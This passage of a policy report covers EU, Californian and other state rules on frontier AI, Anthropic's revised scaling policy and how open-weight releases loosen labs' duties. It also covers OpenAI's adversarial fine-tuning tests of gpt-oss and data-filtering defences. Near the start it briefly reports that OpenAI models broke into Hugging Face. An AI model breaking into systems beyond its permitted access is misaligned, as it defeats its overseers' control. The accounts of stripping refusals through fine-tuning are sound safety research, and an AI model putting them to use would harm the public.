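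The AI Office is also small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained about this and urged the office to be more active (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported further criticism of the Commission's pace and resources.

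A strict approach would also hurt European businesses if it blocked models they depend on. Huxiu reported that Siemens was building Alibaba's Qwen models into its engineering software, and that the Estonian company Floxy had cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

While the EU was preparing to enforce its code, Anthropic rewrote the policy that had started the sequence. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot promise to meet the industry-wide standards alone.

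Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but wanted to prepare for it.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons, including that the thresholds had proved hard to apply, especially in biology. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily show that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the results came in. Some safeguards that later levels might require were beyond any one company. RAND, an American research institute, had judged that stopping the most capable state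 hackers from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but found the US government cared more about competitiveness.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises to set public goals for safety and to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It kept its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including programs that screen requests and answers. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is right, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). This does not commit the company to pausing, so outsiders cannot hold it to doing so.

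Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. After a company withdraws a commitment, other developers have less reason to copy it, and lawmakers have more reason to put it into law.

### How an open release can loosen a closed lab's policy

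Anthropic's change made explicit what several frameworks already allowed. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind says its adoption of some measures may depend on whether the rest of the industry adopts them. Under Meta's framework, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's earlier release could keep a new model below the threshold.

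Anthropic's commitment to pause was never unconditional either. The 2023 version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly rushing AI development. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections.

Open weights are especially likely to trigger such clauses. Suppose a closed lab has a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and it screens every conversation to prevent this. A few months later, another company publishes weights with the same ability. Anyone the closed lab turns away can now download the other model and run it without a filter. The lab's screening now prevents less harm, but it still costs money and sometimes blocks legitimate biologists. Managers who want to relax it can argue that doing so would add little risk.

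If the lab relaxes its screening, the next open-weight developer can cite a less protected closed model when it claims that its own release adds little risk. Each company's decision then makes the other's look more reasonable, while the total risk grows.

Anthropic's current policy sets conditions for relying heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The company must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve. Its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons don't depend on what rivals do.

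Anthropic's strongest remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals and apply only to models that could greatly speed up research. Anthropic will hold such a model back until it has a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model like it. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' safety, provided that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control. One company that published weights of this power could free Anthropic from both promises, because Anthropic would no longer be alone in the lead and the other company could hardly show that it controlled the risk from a model that anyone could download and alter.

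### Whether the law holds when the policy weakens

Anthropic's revision did not change its duties in Europe. The company is still a signatory of the EU code, which allows it to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The code has no general exception for a company whose rival is less careful. Anthropic has a separate document for legal requirements, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and says it will use such documents wherever the law requires more than its own policy.

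In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main risks in its safety framework. Three months later, the EU published its code of practice, which requires signatories to examine four risks, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. The timing is consistent with the EU having influenced Google DeepMind, although the company may already have been planning the change.

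But the code lets each signatory set its own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. Safeguards must be "appropriate", and a company can meet that standard by following best practice, which the code defines as what developers of these models accept as best. If the leading labs all relaxed their safeguards, the legal minimum could fall too. The testing requirements are firmer because they call for the state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond best practice.

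A rival's open release can also weaken the legal duties directly. Under the code, one factor in whether a model poses a weapons risk is whether it would significantly lower the barriers facing an attacker. If a downloadable model has already lowered them, a company can argue that its new model makes little further difference.

The code requires signatories to protect their models against theft, but it explicitly exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But with the best open model about three months behind the best closed one on general tests in December 2026, a closed model could lose this protection within months of its release. The exemption applies even if the open model's developer never signed the code or complied with the Act, so a release by DeepSeek or Moonshot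 could end an American lab's duty in Europe to protect a model's weights.

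## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed two bills to write company safety frameworks into state law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including those caused by copies that other people had modified. SB 53 mainly makes developers disclose how they manage such risks.

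### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million. The threshold for operations is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model of summer 2024, was trained with a little over a third of the operations in the bill's threshold, so the bill would have affected later open releases rather than existing ones.

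Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and when it would shut the model down. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies of this kind in late 2023, a few months before Wiener introduced the bill. The compute threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research centre.

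The bill also turned the labs' promise to hold back dangerous models into a legal requirement. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Strong voluntary policies at a few labs could therefore have raised the legal standard for other developers, including those that published weights.

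Developers would have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The maximum penalty for any covered model would have been at least about $10 million.

### Modified copies and the shutdown duty

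SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model promptly. A developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so critics read the requirement as a ban on publishing the weights of covered models. Wiener narrowed the requirement, and the final text applied only to training runs and to models and copies "controlled by" the developer. A company that published weights would have needed to be able to shut down the model only on its own servers.

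It was harder to settle who should be responsible for modified copies. Suppose a company spent $200 million training a covered model and then published the weights. A user who spent $500 on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals would have had no duties under SB 1047, but the company would have had to account for such changes in its tests before release. Another firm that fine-tuned the model with 4 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $20 million would have become the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties.

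The threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The EU later chose a similar threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. The California bill went further than the EU's rules by expressly requiring the original developer to consider what people below the threshold might do.

The final wording appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, the definition of a modified copy included small amounts of fine-tuning only if they cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded the cheap changes that worried people most. Developers would still have had to test for "post-training modifications", a term that explicitly included removing safeguards.

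Open-weight developers gained some other concessions. They would have had to report safety incidents involving modified copies only if they controlled those copies, and one of the nine seats on a new state board would have gone to a member of the open-source community. An earlier draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, exempted developers from most duties if they could give reasonable assurance that their model would not come close to a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. Developers of closed models could have shown this more easily. A committee proposed removing the exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final bill did not include the exemption.

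### Positions on the bill

Anthropic asked for changes before it would support SB 1047. In a July 2024 letter, it objected to penalties for companies that had not yet caused any harm and to a new state agency with power over technical details. At the time, the bill included a Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance (Orrick, 2024) and required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety (Foley & Lardner, 2024). In August, Wiener dropped the division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and limited the penalties. He said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he wasn't certain.

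These changes are good evidence that a lab influenced the bill's wording, since the requests came first and the bill's author acknowledged them. They also weakened the bill. The change to "reasonable care" was probably the most useful one for open weights, because a developer can take care over a release even though it can hardly give assurances about everything strangers will do with the weights.

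OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive companies out of California, and that Congress should regulate the risks of frontier models. Meta also opposed the bill, mainly because of its effect on open releases. Meta argued that developers could not foresee or control everything others might do with published weights, so they would publish less under the bill.

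Researchers who supported open models made the same argument, though they had less money at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would hurt universities and small firms because they rely on large companies' weights. She objected partly to the shutdown duty, and that part of her objection had lost much of its force by the final text. The concern about modified copies remained reasonable, because a cautious legal department might well have decided that keeping a model closed was safer than having to prove later that the company had tested for every plausible modification.

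Supporters, including Yoshua Bengio, thought the bill ought to work this way. In their view, a company shouldn't publish a model's weights if it can't show that the model will be reasonably safe after someone removes its refusals. The disagreement was partly about who should bear the burden when a model's safety was uncertain, and better tests could have narrowed it only a little.

### The federal report on open weights

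The federal government was studying the same question. In an executive order, Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on powerful models with widely available weights. In July 2024, the NTIA advised against restricting the weights of models then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

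The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk. It recommended that the government collect evidence about them, compare it with agreed signs of danger and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access. SB 1047 would have required each developer to assess its own model before release, whereas the NTIA wanted the government to monitor the whole field before deciding whether anyone should have to withhold weights. This approach protected the benefits of openness, but monitoring can help prevent harm only if the government spots a dangerous capability before someone releases a model that has it.

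The NTIA report was not binding, and there is little sign that it was decisive in SB 1047's veto. In his veto message, Newsom asked for a more empirical basis for regulation but did not cite the NTIA.

### The veto

Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 selected models. He wrote that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that a law based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that it could hold back useful innovation. He did not mention open weights.

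Newsom's point about size is serious for open models. Four months after his veto, DeepSeek released R1, which was trained with about a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold. But the point doesn't explain why he signed SB 53 a year after the veto, since that law uses the same threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. He accepted the narrow coverage once the duties were lighter.

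After the veto he appointed a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a better approach. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and summed up their principles as "trust but verify". According to CSIS, the report recommended transparency, evaluation by outside experts and whistleblower protections.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliated companies' revenue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). GovBuddy's *SB 53* page has the full text.

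SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it decides whether to release a model. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. It may weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company could delete a promise to pause, as Anthropic did from its voluntary policy in February 2026, and still comply.

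With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. About every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from models it uses internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

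The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that could face it. Smaller developers have to publish basic facts about a model and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### Duties that end when the weights are public

SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment because it defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying. Open-weight developers therefore have to publish the same documents as closed-weight developers. SB 1047 and SB 53 differ more in the duties that would still have some effect after the weights are published.

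| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required for large developers | Same as for closed models |
| Risk from modified copies | Developer must test for it | No specific duty | Tests can prevent harm only before release |
| Unreasonably risky release | Prohibited | Allowed | A ban works only before release |
| Shutdown | For models the developer controls | No duty | None on downloaded copies |
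| Protection of weights | Required | Only for unreleased weights | Ends in practice at publication |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Developer may never learn of an incident |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional | Same as for closed models |

The difficulty is clearest in incident reporting. If a criminal uses a closed model in an attack, the developer may find the conversations in its records. If the criminal uses downloaded weights, the developer has no such records and might learn about the attack from the news, if anyone identifies the model. The same legal duty therefore produces much less information about open models.

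SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on modified copies. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. SB 53 does not require the original developer to test for tampering, though a developer that chooses to do so must then follow its own framework.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 on marginal risk. Both bills excluded harm from information that people could already get elsewhere. Under SB 1047, that could include information from any model too small for the law to cover, such as R1. SB 53 counts only sources other than general-purpose AI models, so a developer can't claim that its model's instructions for making a weapon add no risk because a rival's open model already provides them. This removes one way an open release can loosen a closed lab's duties, although it affects only what the lab must assess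 and disclose.

The compute threshold excludes many open models. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though CAISI had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. By May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number was presumably higher, since several labs do not disclose their training compute. The law does not exempt foreign developers, but a state attorney general would have difficulty pursuing a Chinese company that crossed the threshold without telling anyone.

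Legislators acknowledged this gap in the law's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest account of SB 53's first year. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence. Governments may write bad rules if they act early, but waiting may mean they act too late. California requires companies to disclose how they assess risk, and hopes to learn enough from the disclosures to write better rules later.

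Singer and colleagues thought the state still needed more capable evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research. They thought it also had to settle practical matters, such as how detailed a company's framework should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. Two people who worked on the study later joined labs with an interest in these rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also helped to lead Newsom's expert group, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI.

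The law provides few ways to check what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the reports are useful.

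### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. An earlier version covered some models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks this provision was probably a response to DeepSeek. It was the provision most likely to reach cheap open-weight models, but the final law omitted it. The final law also omitted an outside audit that companies had fiercely opposed.

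By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the final RAISE Act dropped the requirement that a harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That requirement could have helped an open-weight developer argue that someone else's modifications, rather than its own release, had caused the harm.

Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to hire independent auditors every year and publish the results. According to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), this is the first state requirement of its kind. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They had disagreed earlier that year, when OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability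 for catastrophes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a different bill, on safety plans and incident reports.

### Massachusetts

The two companies disagreed again over AI legislation in Massachusetts. Senator Barry Finegold's original bill resembled SB 1047. It included a shutdown duty and banned unreasonably risky releases. The Massachusetts Legislature's October 2025 redraft, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), instead took its title and definitions from SB 53. In July 2026 the state Senate put its AI rules into a large economic development bill and strengthened them.

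The amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to publish a report on their models' risks at least every 180 days. Outside evaluators would test the models at least every 120 days and publish their findings. They would have access to unredacted documents and the company's most capable models. A separate yearly audit would check whether the company had followed its framework and other parts of the law.

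Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the strongest AI legislation in the country. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that OpenAI preferred the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. OpenAI also warned that frequent reviews would delay models that could improve cybersecurity. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* that Google also opposed the bill.

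Anthropic had less to lose from the provision because its policy already promised risk reports at least every six months, some with outside review. The similarity between the provision and the policy suggests that the Senate drew on Anthropic's practice, although safety groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project also supported the provision. The similarity also helps explain why rivals suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that suit it.

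The timing of the evaluations is a weakness for open weights. A company could publish a model the day after one evaluation, and the next might come almost four months later. The evaluators might have seen the model during development, but the amendment does not require them to approve its release or to test a version without safeguards. Ryan noted that the state could not use their findings to halt development.

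The proposal may not become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported in early December that negotiators from the two chambers had been discussing the wider bill since 30 July. The House version had no AI provisions, and the bill will lapse if the negotiators don't agree by 5 January 2027.

### How much the labs' support mattered

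A sceptical explanation for these outcomes is that labs help pass transparency laws because the laws place little burden on them. SB 53's history offers some support for this. Its findings state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, so the law required them to continue what they were doing. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators had removed a future audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that followed industry practice passed and more demanding ones did not.

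But a lab's support was not enough to save a bill, and it was not clearly necessary to pass one. SB 1047 passed both chambers despite opposition from OpenAI and Meta, and Governor Newsom then vetoed it despite Anthropic's cautious approval. SB 53 also had the backing of Newsom's experts, which may have mattered more to him than any company's letter. And both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted independent audits in Illinois, which cost more than publishing a document. The labs' practices clearly influenced what SB 53 requires, but it is less certain that their support affected whether it passed.

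Defenders of disclosure reply that a light requirement can prepare the way for a stronger one. Auditors can check a company's practices against its published framework, and legislators can learn from incident reports which problems need a rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The states' record so far fits this view fairly well. Illinois added an audit requirement ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for independent evaluations the same month.

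But the stronger duties have so far applied to the same few companies. New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts Senate focused on developers of the most expensive models, and New York dropped a provision that might have covered cheaper ones. California's disclosures will therefore reveal a good deal about Anthropic and OpenAI but little about a company that publishes a capable model trained with less compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can extend them to such a company.

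## Safety tests before American labs publish weights

SB 53 lets developers decide whether to test what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. OpenAI had already run such a test before Governor Newsom signed the law. On 5 August 2025, nearly two months before the signing, it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first major open-weight language models since GPT-2.

Probably neither California's law nor the EU's rules on systemic risk would have required this test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at about 40% of their peak speed, that comes to roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's.

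### Testing the version an attacker would use

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this method is flawed because a determined attacker can modify the weights and use a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI therefore adapted versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested them without publishing them.

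Events soon supported this reasoning. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good equipment, access to specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could extensively modify a published one. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its own best training methods.

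OpenAI's safety framework tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI left the third out of its tests because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and further training was unlikely to change this. For the other two, it tested whether the modified model reached "High" capability. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. Only weeks before, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology.

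OpenAI also assessed the marginal risk, which it weighed more heavily than in earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were public. It compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

### How close gpt-oss came to the threshold

| Test | Human benchmark | Modified gpt-oss-120b |
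|---|---|---|
| Written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% (experts' consensus) | Below |
| Correcting published lab procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Correcting unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | No success without hints |

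The modified model was strong on biology knowledge but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. On a test of laboratory know-how, it scored below the experts' consensus but above about 80% of individual experts. It scored one point higher than o3 on that test and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests.

No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 at hacking. The extra training made little difference, mostly because the model's weaknesses were general. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

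OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because at least one existing model came close to gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues said these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

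The second conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and the modified gpt-oss was generally stronger. Then Moonshot and Alibaba released their models during the tests, and the gap largely closed. However, OpenAI hadn't adapted any of the Chinese models for misuse, so it probably underestimated them and overstated its own model's contribution.

Because small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

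### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. SecureBio also ran its own tests. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. For instance, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that nobody had put online, and it explained more clearly what it assumed about attackers.

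METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 of the recommendations and counted eight of them as implemented, whereas OpenAI counted nine. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the published paper differed from an earlier draft, but METR said it had not changed its conclusions.

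METR's main unresolved concern was how OpenAI defined High. The earlier model o3 had beaten the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on correcting published lab procedures, seemed especially important in deciding whether a model was High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not reveal them and described its decision as holistic. Outsiders can see most of the scores but, without the thresholds, can't check whether they justify the conclusion.

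Özcan and colleagues complained that OpenAI had measured its model against "a moving target" and had decided, without external oversight, to release it. The second complaint is a little unfair to the reviewers, who improved the tests, though none of them could stop the release.

### Why a good result can go out of date

The test gives a useful estimate of what a skilled and well-funded attacker could have gained from gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI was among the best at this kind of training, so its failure to reach High is evidence that most attackers would have failed too.

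The result is still only an estimate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that restoring material OpenAI had filtered out of the training data might have made the model more dangerous. They also did not try combining gpt-oss with other models, although an attacker could use a different model for each part of a task.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker working offline on a private copy might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network, so many failures would probably attract attention.

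The more basic problem is that the weights remain available as methods and tools improve, so someone can adapt gpt-oss in 2027 in ways that were not possible when OpenAI tested it. METR noted another possibility that the test excluded, which is that a biology company with a larger budget could retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the result, and an attacker could then use it. OpenAI could repeat its test as methods improve, and a worrying result would at least warn defenders.

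Zhang quoted the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang proposes that developers state in advance the kind of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI was more explicit than most about skill, infrastructure and money but gave no limit on time. If every developer assumes a different attacker, their results will be hard to compare.

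### Filtering the training data

A lab that cannot rule out misuse after release can filter the most dangerous material out of the training data. The best public evidence for this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford.

Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A list of keywords flagged documents that might contain hazardous biology, about 8% of the main training set. The strictest filter removed all of them. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to restore harmless documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

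The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology, and on one form of the test they did no better than guessing. Their general knowledge did not decline. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on related text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

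Filtering also kept working after the researchers fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The filtered models gained no knowledge of hazardous biology, whereas a leading alternative defence quickly stopped working. This matters for open weights because most people who adapt a model don't intend to make it dangerous.

How much protection 10,000 steps offers is debatable. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to do that could continue for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues thought good data would be harder to obtain than computing time. Even the harmless substitute they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and assembling dangerous material would require rare expertise.

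Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as a scientific paper. Adding a second defence helped with this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.
- The models were about one-seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that was related to weapons but harmless in itself.
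- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour, such as producing abusive text. A model can pick up that sort of behaviour without learning any particular fact.

OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained on the full datasets. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large biology dataset. But it suggests that a company can say it limited its training data without making the model much less knowledgeable.

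Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell the difference. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big labs "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering leaves a developer with one version of a model, which is as limited for a vaccine researcher as it is for a terrorist. To offer both a full and a restricted version, the developer would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried to get several versions from a single training run. Most of the researchers worked at AE Studio, a technology company, and two worked at Anthropic.

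A training method called GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on general text, the shared part of the network learns as usual. When it trains on virology, the virology module always learns, but the shared part learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the module. A developer could delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories.

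Roland and colleagues measured what remained by how much of its training an ordinary model would need to predict text on the subject equally well, so a lower figure means better removal. In a small experiment with children's stories, deleting the module for one topic left the model with ability on that topic equivalent to 61% of normal training, compared with 65% for a model trained without those stories. Both figures are well above zero because much of the skill of predicting any story comes from knowing the language. Both methods kept about 95% on the topics the researchers wanted to retain.

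They then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM removed each subject about as well as filtering did, and producing five versions took a fifth of the training compute that filtering needed. GRAM did much better than filtering when half of the training documents had no subject labels. The model's remaining ability in a removed subject was equivalent to 60% of normal training, compared with 85% for filtering. This could be valuable, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

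The results also held across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal was more thorough in larger models. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

But Roland and colleagues tested only a weak attack. They tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, around 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used, and expected a larger attack to partly succeed. They also didn't study how the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic called the results preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* and said that it had not used GRAM in any of its production models and might never do so. Later that July, however, it mentioned the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

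Both methods are likely to have more trouble with hacking than with biology. Much dangerous biology depends on particular experimental findings, which a filter can look for. Finding a security flaw requires many of the same skills as writing good software, and a developer can't remove those without ruining the model for programming. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could break into a computer system. Moonshot has since tried removing cyberattack material from a much larger model.

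### Meta's limits and Thinking Machines' stages

A lab can also respond to a worrying test result by withholding the weights or delaying their release. In its February 2025 framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk.

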